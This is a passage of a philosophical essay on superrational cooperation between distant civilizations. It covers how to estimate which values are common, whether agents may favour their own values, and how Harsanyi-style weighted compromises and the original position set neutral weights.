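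This is compatible with the finding that people think their own opinions are common, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose 80% of people support a policy, supporters guess that 60% do, and opponents guess that 40% do. Each group's guess leans towards its own opinion, and both guesses are much too low. An agent who relies on her impression of her neighbours can therefore overestimate or underestimate how common a value is. She would get better evidence by asking them about their own values than by asking them to guess what other people value, or by guessing herself.

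The studies are also evidence that many Americans care about people they will never meet. They are fairly weak evidence of how much these Americans care, since people can tell a researcher that they support a policy without giving anything up.

### What people want for distant societies

Someone may favour legalizing cannabis and still be uneasy when her daughter starts smoking it. Oesterheld calls attitudes to things close to home "near values" and attitudes to distant things "far values". An agent in another galaxy who wants to help this woman can do nothing about her daughter, so only her far values matter to him. Most research on morality is about how people treat those around them, so it may be a poor guide to what they would want from distant cooperators.

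Hardly anyone has studied how people feel about alien civilizations, so Oesterheld relies on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or social terms. If it is right, studies of how people think about the far future can stand in for studies of how they think about aliens. Abstract thinking may also change which values people emphasize. Jamie Luguri and Jaime Napier found that it weakened people's preference for loyalty, authority and purity, so a survey of everyday morality could overstate the importance of these values to distant cooperation.

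In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked people to imagine their society in 2050 after a change such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws, success against climate change or a shift in the power of religious groups. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems (such as crime and inequality), its economic and technological development, its values, and its people's warmth, morality and competence. Across the eight studies, only the predictions about benevolence, meaning people's warmth and morality, were consistently linked to participants' support for the change today.

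If this holds for distant societies generally, many agents may care most about whether faraway strangers are good to one another. That would surprise most moral philosophers, who seldom discuss the view that we should fill the world with kind people for its own sake.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The eight studies had only 595 participants in total, or about 74 each, and they asked about society in 2050, so their results may not apply to societies in other galaxies. The researchers also didn't ask participants how much welfare the future society would contain overall. Someone who wants to reduce suffering would support a policy that made people kinder because kind people cause less suffering, so her answers could look the same as those of someone who values kindness in itself. Predictions about crime and other social problems were less consistently linked to support, which counts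 somewhat against this explanation because those problems also involve suffering. People who agree that benevolence is important may also mean different things by it. Oesterheld doubts that a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim have the same conduct in mind.

Later work only partly supports the result. Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, asked 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students, what their country would be like if people acted against climate change. Those who expected a more caring and moral community were more willing to act, and so were those who expected economic and scientific progress. Both expectations were linked to willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change was important. Benevolence was no longer the only expectation with such a link, though its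 link varied less from country to country. The pattern also held among the 908 participants who didn't believe in climate change, for whom progress was especially important.

These are correlations, so they don't show that the prospect of a kinder society makes anyone act. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* describes two experiments, with 1,664 Americans, that came closer to testing this. Participants read a text that justified climate policy by the risks it would reduce, its economic benefits, its health benefits or the stronger community it would build. Their support was about the same whichever text they read. The researchers modelled parts of the experiments on an earlier climate study by Bain's group, not on the 2013 studies, so this isn't a failed replication of those. People might also want a kinder society but not be convinced by a short text that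 climate policy would bring one about.

No one in these studies was asked about a society they would never belong to. Oesterheld treats the 2013 result as an illustration until others replicate it, and says it shouldn't yet have much effect on what anyone does. This seems about right. The larger study makes it more likely that people want future societies to be benevolent, among other things, but less likely that benevolence is the main thing they want.

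### Stated or idealized values

Oesterheld introduces idealized preferences, which are the preferences someone would have after learning more or thinking harder. In his example, a thirsty woman asks Steve for a glass of water, not knowing, as he does, that it is poisoned. She would change her mind if she knew, and most of us think Steve should refuse. Many people who eat meat, for example, know little about factory farms. If they would object to meat once they knew more, it isn't obvious whether a census of values should count them for it or against it.

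For a compromise, Oesterheld would count whatever guides an agent's choices, moral or not. He would idealize an agent's values only in ways the agent would accept, because he would want others to treat his own values the same way. The thirsty woman would presumably be grateful to learn about the poison, but nobody would accept a procedure that included a hypnotic scripture. A more ordinary difficulty is that the order in which people meet moral arguments can affect their conclusions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found this even among philosophers. Someone's idealized values may therefore depend on which book she would have read first. We also can't ask distant agents which procedures they would accept.

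Oesterheld warns that when people idealize others' values, they tend to shift them towards their own. For example, he is tempted to think that environmentalists would favour intervening in nature, or even destroying habitats, if they understood how much wild animals suffer. But an environmentalist could equally decide that Oesterheld would want nature left alone if he had spent more time contemplating its beauty. He compares this to a mother who reasons that everyone would put her son first if they knew him as well as she does.

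Assuming that others would share one's values if they were better informed could badly distort an estimate of prevalence. Suppose that 15% of agents are suffering reducers and 15% are environmentalists. A suffering reducer assumes that two thirds of the environmentalists would join her side if they were better informed, which raises her own share to 25%. An environmentalist makes the opposite assumption and also gets 25%. In the ten civilizations' situation, each decides not to compromise because 25% is above the threshold of 2/9. The two estimates can't both be right, since they add up to 50% and the two groups together make up only 30% of agents.

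Counting only stated values would avoid this bias, but it would also require Steve to hand over the glass. Idealizing a person's values is safer when she lacks a plain fact she would want to know than when she would have to be persuaded. Most disagreements about ultimate values would take persuasion to resolve, so an agent should be suspicious whenever idealization makes her own values more common.

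### What evolution would favour elsewhere

An agent can also consider how values arise. Almost all intelligent beings in the universe presumably evolved or descend from beings that did. Oesterheld suggests taking the values found on Earth and asking whether evolution would tend to produce each one anywhere or whether it is an accident of our history. A taboo on eating pork is probably an accident, but evolution would probably tend to produce concern for those who return favours.

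*The Convergent Path to the Stars* makes an ambitious case that the values of spacefaring civilizations are more alike than people tend to assume. Natural selection can favour cooperation, for instance because relatives share genes, partners return favours, or a reputation for helping attracts help. None of these reasons depends on human anatomy. Any species that needs food and offspring would also benefit from finding some things pleasant and others painful, and any society that shares out scarce goods has to deal with cheats.

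It also argues that a series of contests narrows the field, with life based on carbon and water beating other kinds of life, one species dominating its planet, and then certain regions, countries, companies and individuals gaining control of the technology for settling space. The piece sets out only the case in favour. Its reasoning is most convincing where it relies on chemistry or game theory, which are the same everywhere, and less convincing on countries and technology companies, where it largely describes the history of one planet.

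Even the better-supported part is of limited use for cooperation, because it mostly predicts values directed at those nearby, such as love for one's own children and goodwill towards partners one can meet. A species that feels pain will avoid its own pain but may not mind anyone else's. To infer that concern for strangers in other galaxies is widespread, an agent has to assume that evolved minds often extend their sympathies well beyond what selection required.

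Finnveden points out that if some humans have a value that applies to the whole universe, we know that evolved species sometimes come to hold it. But a single example doesn't show how often this happens, especially when the people drawing the inference belong to that species. For values that no human holds, we have to rely on basic guesses, such as that aliens would prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbours to hostile ones.

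Finnveden also considers whether concern about suffering might be more widespread than any particular idea of a good future. Some people who think human values are fragile believe that a good future is hard to get right, whereas suffering is enough to make a future bad. If so, far more aliens might share our concern about suffering than our idea of a good future. As an example, he supposes that ten times as many agents share your conception of suffering as share your conception of a good future, but that their decisions correlate with yours half as much on average. Reducing suffering would then be 10 × 1/2 = 5 times as valuable as before, relative to bringing about the future you hope for.

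Both numbers are made up, and Finnveden says this is the proposal he has thought about least. A suffering reducer should also keep in mind that the conclusion is convenient for her. Still, the argument gives her a reason to expect her aim to be common that doesn't depend on her holding it. The argument would be weaker if aliens disagreed about which minds can suffer or whether suffering is sometimes deserved.

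### Which civilizations last

A value system could be common among young civilizations but have little influence later if those who hold it tend to destroy themselves. Oesterheld's *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse* starts from the fact that we see no sign of other civilizations, although our galaxy has a great many planets. One explanation is that some step between lifeless matter and the settlement of space is very hard. An early hard step, such as the origin of complex cells, makes civilizations rare without favouring any values, but a late one may favour some values over others.

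Suppose that half of all civilizations are peaceful and half are warlike, and that 50% of the peaceful ones survive the invention of nuclear weapons but only 5% of the warlike ones do. About 91% of the survivors are then peaceful. If asteroids destroy most civilizations instead, the survivors are still half peaceful and half warlike.

We don't know which of these is closer to the truth, and it is hard to infer anything more specific from peacefulness. Oesterheld's list of traits that might go with it includes both democracy and global authoritarianism, and both using and not using weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent. If the obstacle is a danger that requires large-scale cooperation, such as global warming, careful and well-coordinated civilizations would do better. If it is a lack of interest in leaving home, adventurous ones would have more influence. This last effect could be small,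 because more space and energy help with almost any aim, so a civilization could want them without loving exploration. Oesterheld calls all these claims speculative and doesn't expect them to have strong practical implications without further work.

Filters also raise the question of whether to count agents or weigh them by what they can do. A thousand civilizations that each last a century may contain more superrational reasoners than one that fills a galaxy, but they could do much less for anyone else. An agent who wants to know how much help to expect should therefore give the large civilization more weight, just as the powerful get more weight in the bargains Tomasik describes.

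### Who accepts superrationality?

Oesterheld looks for groups on Earth whose members already reason in a roughly superrational way. In 2012 and 2013 surveys of LessWrong, a website devoted to rationality, about ten times as many users favored taking one box in Newcomb's problem as favored taking both. People who favor one box would usually also accept superrational cooperation. Surveys of this and related communities found that members were overwhelmingly liberal and cared more about animals than most people in rich Western countries do. If superrational agents everywhere are like this, many of them share the suffering reducer's concerns.

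But these people read the same essays and often know one another, so their views are far from independent. Philosophers are a larger and more varied group, and among them Oesterheld found almost no connection between answers to Newcomb's problem and values. The strongest correlation he reports with taking one box is 0.15, for describing one's own work as Wittgensteinian, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in answers (0.15²). The correlations with the trolley problem were too weak for him to mention.

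Superrational agents may have unusual values by the standards of their own planets. Cooperation is worth more to people whose values differ from those of everyone around them, and a commentary from the Center on Long-Term Risk adds that people may think about it more often if their aims conflict with other people's. Oesterheld also expects game theorists and others who are used to describing goals as utility functions to see the point of superrational cooperation sooner.

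These arguments support different conclusions. People who see themselves as similar to others should find it easier to believe that their decisions match other people's, and some evidence suggests that such people tend to be conservative, unlike LessWrong users. Early supporters of an idea may also differ from later ones. In 1970, computer users had rare technical skills and the patience to acquire them, but the average user over the following decades was much more ordinary. If superrationality spreads in the same way elsewhere, the values of a whole civilization may be a better guide than those of its early supporters.

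Some of the agents who accept superrationality may not be biological. Oesterheld thinks computer emulations of brains could come to outnumber the species they copied, since anyone with the hardware can duplicate them and speed them up. He also thinks they might be more open to superrational reasoning. They would start with the values of the people whose brains were scanned, although he suggests such a transition could make a society more conservative. By Finnveden's definition, an artificial intelligence that does what its makers intended has the values of the species that built it, so counting it separately would add no new value system and would only change how much influence those values have.

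Misaligned AIs, whose values are very different from what their makers intended, would add to the range of values to be counted, but evolution and surveys of humans offer little help in guessing what they want. Finnveden thinks these AIs are less likely than evolved aliens to belong to the relevant population, because their minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours, so our choices are weaker evidence of theirs. They may also have no interest in superrationality or in what happens far away. He is uncertain whether we have any reason of this kind to care about their values, but would be surprised if such a reason made those values count for more than half as much as our own.

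## May an agent give its own values extra weight?

After making her best estimate of how common each value system is, an agent might still give her own more weight than the estimate supports because it is hers. Most of us accept similar favouritism in everyday life, such as a parent buying her daughter a violin even though the money would do more good for someone else's child. But agents who compromise to get more of what they want can end up with less if they all favour their own values.

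Suppose two agents face identical situations and their decisions are perfectly correlated. Each can keep a benefit of 1 or give the other a benefit of 1.9. If each counts her own values double, keeping is worth 2 × 1 = 2 to her and giving is worth 1.9, so they both keep and get 1 each. If they had counted both value systems equally, they would both have given and got 1.9 each.

Oesterheld argues that the same thing can happen with any bias, however small. There could always be a trade in which the recipient gains slightly more than the giver loses, and biased agents would turn it down. He sees this as an extension of the case for cooperating at all. If an agent favours her own values, this is evidence that the others favour theirs.

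Biased agents could also gain by trading again. In the example, one agent maximizes 2u₁ + u₂ and the other maximizes u₁ + 2u₂. These aims still differ, so the agents can compromise again. If each counts her own new aim double, the first agent maximizes 2(2u₁ + u₂) + (u₁ + 2u₂) = 5u₁ + 4u₂, which favours her by only 1.25 to 1. After another round the weights are 14 to 13, and they get closer to equal with each further round.

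The loss from a small bias is tiny, however. Suppose each agent gets many chances to give up a benefit of 1 to help the other, and the other's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4.

| Weight on own values relative to the other's | How often each agent keeps the benefit | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|
| Own values only | Always | 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 1.625 |
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 2 |
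| 1.1 to 1 | 27.5% | 2.124 |
| Equal | 25% | 2.125 |

Agents who give their own values double weight lose about a ninth of the gains from cooperating. Those who give them 1.1 times the weight lose only about a thousandth, because the trades they turn down would have achieved very little. This argument is therefore strong against heavy favouritism but weak against a slight preference for one's own values.

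### Why different weights waste opportunities

Oesterheld was moderately confident that every biased compromise is wasteful, but he had no formal proof. Treutlein later proved a theorem that covers many cases. It concerns whether an outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

The theorem assumes that utilities are additive, meaning that each agent's total is the sum of what every agent separately contributes to it. If all agents maximize the same weighted sum of utilities, with every weight above zero, the outcome is Pareto optimal. If any two agents use weights in different proportions, and each agent's frontier is smooth, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. An agent's frontier is the set of best combinations of benefits she can produce for the various parties, and it is smooth if the rate at which she can trade one party's benefit for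 another's changes gradually.

Suppose Alice and Bob each count their own values double. Alice will stop helping Bob once another small sacrifice would gain him only twice what she loses, and Bob will stop at the corresponding point. If each then gives up another 0.01, each gets about 0.02 from the other, for a net gain of about 0.01. Such trades are possible whenever their exchange rates between the two value systems differ, as they do here because Alice and Bob weight those systems differently.

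Some value systems don't meet the first condition. For example, someone who cares about the average happiness of everyone in the universe can't add up separate contributions. The second condition fails when an agent has only a few options. The suffering reducer could gain 1 for her own values or 100 for the art lovers'. Even if she counted her own values fifty times as much as theirs, she would still choose art, so her bias would leave no one worse off.

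All agents have to use the same set of weights, but that set can give some values more weight than others. If Alice and Bob both counted Alice's values double, the outcome would be Pareto optimal, although Bob might reasonably object. The theorem is therefore an argument against each agent favouring its own values, but like Harsanyi's theorem, it doesn't determine which weights they should share.

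Treutlein also assumes here that the agents know one another's values and options. Without that knowledge, an agent could have good reason to favour her own values, for instance because holding them is some evidence that they are common. Her choice might also be weaker evidence about what agents with other values will do. But neither reason would justify favouring her own values if she came to think that the others' values were as common as hers and that her choice was equally strong evidence about what those agents would do.

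### Equal weight without equal influence

An agent who weights all value systems equally may still spend most of her time serving her own. She usually understands her own values better than a stranger's, so she can serve them more effectively. The suffering reducer, for instance, may have spent years learning what causes pain, but she has no experience of alien art.

Suppose that in the example with benefits from 0 to 4, she misunderstands what the other agent wants half the time, and then does no good. Trying to give a benefit of 3 is then worth 1.5 on average. With equal weights, she should give only when the possible benefit is more than 2, so she keeps half the time. An agent who understood the other perfectly but gave her own values double weight would do the same. We could tell them apart by teaching them more about the other's values, since only the impartial agent would start giving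 more often.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because almost anyone can say that she understands her own cause best and should therefore pursue it. Oesterheld suggests asking whether cooperators with other values would plausibly make the same decision in your position. An art lover in the suffering reducer's position, in a nearly painless world, might agree that the inhabitants know more about relieving pain than about art. But she would probably still want them to make art, because so little pain is left to relieve.

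### Keeping a deal that turned out badly

Even when both parties accept equal weights, one of them may later learn that the compromise puts her at a disadvantage. In Oesterheld's cake example, two people agree to maximize the sum of their utilities and then learn that the machine makes vanilla cake. Each unit is worth 1 to the strawberry lover and 2 to the vanilla lover.

The two could now set new weights by counting the strawberry lover's utility double, so that vanilla has the same value in the compromise whoever eats it. Each would then send 1.2 units to the other instead of one unit to herself.

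| | Strawberry lover gets | Vanilla lover gets | What each could expect before knowing the flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| New weights after learning the flavour | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights agreed beforehand | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Superrationality seems to favour changing the weights. The strawberry lover and the vanilla lover think alike, so the strawberry lover's willingness to change them is evidence that the vanilla lover is willing too. The strawberry lover would then get 1.2 instead of nothing.

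But if both would change the weights after losing, they can never get the deal worth 2.2. They know on the first day that they think alike, so each can predict that the loser will want to reopen it. This is why Oesterheld wants them to commit in advance. He recommends being updateless in general, which means following the policy you would have chosen before you learned your position. He also thinks information that would shift the weights could be harmful.

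Resolute choice means sticking to an earlier plan that no longer looks best. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, asks why the time when someone made a plan should have any special authority later. In the cake example, the first day has that authority because it was the last time neither person had an advantage over the other, and because each was then willing to risk getting nothing for the chance of 4.4. If the strawberry lover made that bargain, she should keep it.

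Her obligation is much less clear if she never agreed to the deal and only worked out afterwards that she would have. Humans are closer to this position, since anyone who thinks about a compromise across the universe already knows a lot about her own circumstances. Treutlein avoids the difficulty by assuming that agents can bind themselves, or that they never learn enough to want to leave the deal. He also argues that even an updateless agent must expect to gain from the deal given her initial beliefs. Suppose the strawberry lover had known all along that the machine would probably make vanilla. If v is the probability of vanilla, she could expect 4.4 × (1 − v) from the deal and 2 − v without it. She should refuse equal weights if v is above about 71%.

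Agents who cooperate at a distance may rarely be in her position, because what happens on one world is a small part of what they care about. Suppose the two people had a hundred machines, each equally likely to make either flavour. Someone who kept to equal weights throughout would do better than if both had set new weights for each machine, unless fewer than 38 machines made her favourite flavour, which has a probability of about 0.6%. Similarly, the suffering reducer may lose from the compromise on her own world but gain much more elsewhere.

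### The right to a life of one's own

So far, the agent's reason for not giving her own values extra weight has been that she gets more of what she values in return. Moral philosophers usually discuss partiality in cases where a person gets nothing in return for giving it up, and many of them think partiality can be permissible.

Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, defends an "agent-centred prerogative". On his view, we are always permitted but not always obliged to do what is best overall, and we may give our own interests and projects more weight than they would have from an impartial standpoint. In its simplest form, the prerogative multiplies the agent's own losses. With a multiplier of 2, someone may keep a benefit of 1 when she could instead give a stranger 1.9, but not when she could give 2.1. The two biased agents followed this same rule.

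Scheffler's reason is that a moral theory should make room for what he calls "the natural fact of personal independence". Bennett's *Two Departures from Consequentialism* explains this as the fact that people come to care about their own commitments independently of, and out of proportion to, how much those commitments matter from an impartial standpoint.

In *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, Kagan acknowledges that ordinary morality lets people pursue their own projects when they could do more good in other ways, but he finds Scheffler's argument for this permission inadequate. He also finds arguments by Thomas Nagel and David Heyd inadequate. Nagel holds that some of a person's desires give reasons only to her, and Heyd holds that reasons to pursue our own ends can't be measured against reasons to promote general welfare.

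A prerogative may permit too much. If I may keep £10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life, it isn't obvious why the same multiplier wouldn't let me kill a stranger to gain £10,000. We would need a separate rule against doing harm. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* objects to Scheffler's version on other grounds and proposes a prerogative whose multiplier isn't fixed. It could, for example, be larger when we stand to lose a leg than when we stand to lose a minute.

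Even if Scheffler is right, his argument gives the two agents no reason to count themselves double. They may keep their benefits, but they would then get 1 each when they could have had 1.9. A prerogative protects people from having to make sacrifices for others, and a good compromise isn't a sacrifice, so they don't need that protection here. The prerogative matters more to someone who is unsure about morality. If she has some credence that morality demands nearly everything she owns and some that it includes a prerogative, she needs to take both possibilities into account. Only the second theory gives extra weight to her own projects, and it gets no more influence than her credence in it warrants.

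A similar defence of partiality appeals to autonomy. White (2017), in *The Centrality of One's Own Life*, considers the idea that a person is autonomous only if she has a significant range of options. A compromise that nearly always favours one act might seem to leave her too few. But people often limit their own options, by taking a job or making a promise, and we don't usually think this makes them less autonomous. The worry is more serious for someone who believes that morality limits her options whether or not she agrees.

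### Integrity

In *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), Williams objects that utilitarians can't make sense of integrity. One of his examples is George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. He can have a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it and probably do more harm. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thinks this treats George's opposition to such weapons as just one more desire in the calculation, rather than as one of the commitments that make George's actions his own.

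If the suffering reducer spends her life on art to reduce suffering elsewhere, she has not given up her commitment, though she might worry about losing her integrity. She is like a pacifist who takes a dull office job to pay for peace work.

George's case is harder because he cares about what he himself does, not only about how many weapons exist. Suppose taking the job would be worth −50 by his own values and +5 by everyone else's. With equal weights, he should refuse. The −50 already reflects how strongly he is committed, so giving his values extra weight would count his commitment twice.

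But if the job were worth +51 to everyone else, equal weights would favour taking it. Williams would presumably deny that a difference of one unit could settle the matter, and many people would agree. George could protect himself by staying out of any compromise that might require him to work on weapons. He would then lose the help he could have expected from others, but he may value his integrity more.

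A morally uncertain person has a different worry about integrity. If she is a committed Kantian but gives utilitarianism some credence, she may sometimes have to act on a theory she thinks is probably false, which can feel like a betrayal of her principles. But she gives utilitarianism weight because she herself doubts those principles, and ignoring her doubts wouldn't obviously be more honest than acting on them.

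### Following only your favourite theory

My Favourite Theory gives all the weight to the moral view you find most credible. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. Its main attraction is that you don't have to compare how much is at stake on different theories, which may have no common scale.

They also answered the objection that the rule depends on how finely we divide theories. They proposed counting two versions of a theory as one if you are certain you will never face a choice on which the versions disagree. Someone whose credence is split between two such versions of utilitarianism could then add the two credences together.

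Gustafsson has since changed his mind. He describes someone who is equally confident in two theories, A and B, and who is about to read a new argument that will favour one of them. Suppose it will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. The choice she then faces depends on which theory the argument favours:

| | Value according to A | Value according to B |
|---|---|---|
| **If the argument favours A:** follow A | 5 | 1 |
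| Play safe | 4 | 4 |
| **If the argument favours B:** follow B | 1 | 5 |
| Play safe | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow A in the first case and B in the second. But if A is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour A and a 40% chance that it will favour B. Following her favourite is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while playing safe is worth 4. The figures are the same if B is true. So she knows before reading the argument that My Favourite Theory will do worse on average than playing safe, whichever theory is correct. In this example, that holds whenever the argument will shift her credence by less than 25 percentage points.

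The objection doesn't rely on a common scale, since it compares A's 3.4 only with A's 4, and B's figures only with each other. It also resembles the problem with the two biased agents. Whichever theory is ahead gains 1 while the other loses 3, and both theories do worse on average than if she had always considered both.

She could avoid the problem by making a plan before she reads the argument and sticking to it. But Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore new evidence about what is right, which a conscientious person shouldn't do. The strawberry lover can keep her deal without ignoring such evidence, because the cake's flavour is evidence only of who has won.

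Gustafsson finds the same fault in several other rules that avoid comparing stakes across theories. So if a morally uncertain person follows her favourite theory to avoid such comparisons, she must accept results like this one. Someone certain of her values has only one theory to follow, but she still has to decide how much to do for agents who disagree with her.

### Caring about more than morality

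Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, defends a milder form of partiality, in which people balance their moral commitments against their own interests. He objects that the standard rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness suits only people who care only about morality, while real people can be uncertain about morality and also want a comfortable life. He proposes that, for each moral theory, people ask how much they would want an option if that theory were true, multiply the answer by their credence in the theory, and add up the results as before.

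One of his examples is a lottery winner who could give her money to a malaria charity or to her family. She has 40% credence in an impartial theory that values the donation at 1,000 and helping her family at 10. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours relatives and values the donation at 40 and helping her family at 60. Under the standard rule, the donation scores 424 and helping her family scores 40.

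Suppose that, even if the impartial theory were true, her desire to donate would be only somewhat stronger than her desire to help her family, say 40 to 20. If her desires would match the other theory's values exactly, the charity now scores 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 40 = 40 and her family scores 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44, so on Makins's proposal she should help her family.

This may seem too permissive, since someone who doesn't care about strangers could ignore any theory that required her to help them. Makins replies that he is asking only whether people choose effective means to what they want, and that a rational choice can still be morally wrong. This reply answers the objection to his theory of rationality, but it means the theory can't show that the lottery winner is morally entitled to favour her family.

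Another objection comes from motivational internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. If that motivation always overrode other desires, the lottery winner would want the donation as strongly as the impartial theory says she should, and her own interests would again have no effect on her choice. Makins answers that the judgement may provide only some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. This view is more plausible and fits most people's experience.

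An agent who cooperates with distant strangers has to balance her own interests against her other aims, because a partner in another galaxy can reduce suffering on her behalf but can't do anything for her family. If she would rather keep half her income for her family, she could lose more than she gains by putting all of it into the compromise. She can instead put in the other half and use it to serve everyone's values equally. But holding back half is evidence that similar agents will do the same, so she has to decide whether her family's comfort is worth the help she would lose from all of them.

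## What would make the weights neutral?

Agents in a compromise waste opportunities unless they all use the same weights. But shared weights can still favour one value system so heavily that agents with other values would rather not take part. Since distant agents can't negotiate, they need a rule that each could work out alone and would accept regardless of which value system it favoured. Most attempts to find one build on John Harsanyi's work on how a society should combine its members' preferences.

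### Why a weighted sum?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties and the compromise rank gambles by expected utility, and that the compromise keeps any ranking that all the parties share. Economists call the second assumption the Pareto principle.

Two coin tosses show how tightly these premises constrain the compromise. Here (1, 0) means an outcome that gives the suffering reducer 1 and the art lover 0. One coin leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the other leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0). Each party has an even chance of getting 1 from either coin, so both are indifferent between the coins, and the compromise must rank the coins equally. If it assigns 0 to (0, 0), 3 to (1, 0) and 2 to (0, 1), the first coin is worth 2.5 on average. The second must also be worth 2.5, so (1, 1) must be worth 5, which is 3 + 2.

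In the general proof, two gambles that give every party the same expected utility must rank equally, so the compromise's valuation of a gamble can depend only on those expected utilities. Mixing two gambles averages both the parties' expected utilities and the compromise's valuations. A function that preserves averages is a weighted sum plus a constant. No party needs a negative weight, because an outcome that is better for one party and no worse for the others can't rank lower. Oesterheld notes that Harsanyi's 1955 proof contained an error, but Fishburn, Border and Hammond later published correct proofs.

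The weights 3 and 2 were arbitrary, and the premises would equally allow 5 and 0. But the premises rule out a bonus for treating the parties alike, since (1, 1) must be worth 5 rather than 6. Anyone who wants such a bonus must reject one of the premises.

The Pareto premise is harder to accept when the parties disagree about facts, such as which value system is more common. Suppose the suffering reducer is 90% sure that hers is, and the art lover is 90% sure that his is. They consider a bet in which whoever is right gains 1, the other loses 1, and each loses a further 0.1 for taking part. Each expects 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so both want the bet. But with equal weights it loses 0.2 in total whoever is right, so the compromise should reject it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, accept that anyone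 who combines people's preferences has to assume a single set of probabilities, which distant agents may not share.

### Weights that change with the act

*Accounting for Context* describes a procedure that violates the Pareto principle even though nobody disagrees about probabilities. A firefighting robot can save either a supply of insulin in the room on its left or an unconscious patient in the room on its right. It has some credence in both act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences, and a two-level theory, which evaluates acts by rules where it has them and by calculated consequences where it doesn't. The robot is too slow to calculate reliably, so the procedure lowers its credence in any rating that depends on calculation. The two-level theory gains credence only for the room on the right, because its rule about saving lives covers the patient.

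| | Insulin | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 (credence 0.6) | 0 (credence 0.13) |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 (credence 0.4) | 3 (credence 0.87) |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The paper concludes that the violation isn't a defect.

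This example is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem is about compromises that respect unanimity, and the robot's procedure doesn't respect it. With any single set of credences, the insulin would win by exactly 1, since each theory rates it 1 higher.

Unlike a fixed set of weights, the procedure also makes the robot's choice depend on where each theory's zero point is, which is arbitrary unless the theories share a meaningful zero. For example, adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's ratings changes none of its preferences, but the insulin then wins by 4 to 3. An agent who is unsure what art lovers want should lower her estimate of how much unfamiliar acts would benefit them, rather than copy the robot and lower their weight for those acts.

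### Not knowing who you will be

In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi supposed that you choose a compromise before you know which agent you will be, what you will value or what resources you will have. Philosophers call this standpoint the original position. If you are equally likely to be anyone, you do best on average by maximizing everyone's total utility, so each agent gets the same weight. Oesterheld thinks the original position has extra appeal for updateless agents, who already try to choose from a similar standpoint.

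Equal weight for each agent usually means unequal weight for value systems. Suppose 100 civilizations care about art and one cares about suffering. Each has one unit of resources, and the good that resources do on each world rises with their square root, as in one of Treutlein's models. Assume for now that the two value systems have comparable units. If every civilization divides its resources according to the same weights, the totals are:

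| Weight of art to suffering | Total by art lovers' values | Total by the suffering reducers' values |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 100 | 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| 51 to 1 | 100.98 | 1.98 |
| 100 to 1 | 100.99 | 1.01 |

Someone equally likely to belong to any of the 101 civilizations would expect 99.0 without a compromise and 71.4 with weights of 1 to 1. She does best with weights of 100 to 1, which give her slightly more than 100. The original position therefore supports weighting value systems in proportion to their prevalence.

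Now suppose she knows that one value system is a hundred times as common as the other, but not which. She would still expect 99.0 without a compromise, because she will probably belong to the majority, and the majority does well by itself. So she would not prefer equal weights, even though they look neutral when she has no basis for choosing 100 to 1 over 1 to 100. She would prefer them only if she were equally likely to have either value system, however many agents held it. She could then expect 50.5 without a compromise and 71.4 with one. She therefore has to decide whether to be neutral between agents or between value systems before she can use the original position to choose the weights.

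John Rawls used a similar starting point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. He denied that people in the original position should treat themselves as equally likely to be anyone. He argued that they have no basis for such probabilities and might end up in a position they couldn't accept, so they should choose principles that protect the worst-off. Rawls was concerned with goods such as liberty, opportunity and income, not utility. But if we apply the same caution to the table, we would choose 1 to 1, where the worse-off side gets 71.4.

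This rule requires no estimate of prevalence, but only because it ignores prevalence. If a single agent had values that were almost impossible to satisfy, everyone else would have to serve those values first. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, object to a similar rule for moral theories because it ignores how much credence each theory has.

### Strawberry and vanilla

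Even an agent who knew exactly how common every value system was would have to choose a unit for each. In another of Oesterheld's cake examples, one person likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and another likes both equally. If s and v are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla that a person gets, we can write the second person's utility as s + v. For the first person, 4s + v and 400s + 100v express exactly the same preferences. Suppose we give all the cake to whoever adds most to the sum:

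| First person's utility | Who gets the strawberry | Who gets the vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04s + 0.01v | The second person | The second person |
| 4s + v | The first person | Either |
| 400s + 100v | The first person | The first person |

Giving everyone a weight of 1 is therefore not neutral until we have chosen a scale.

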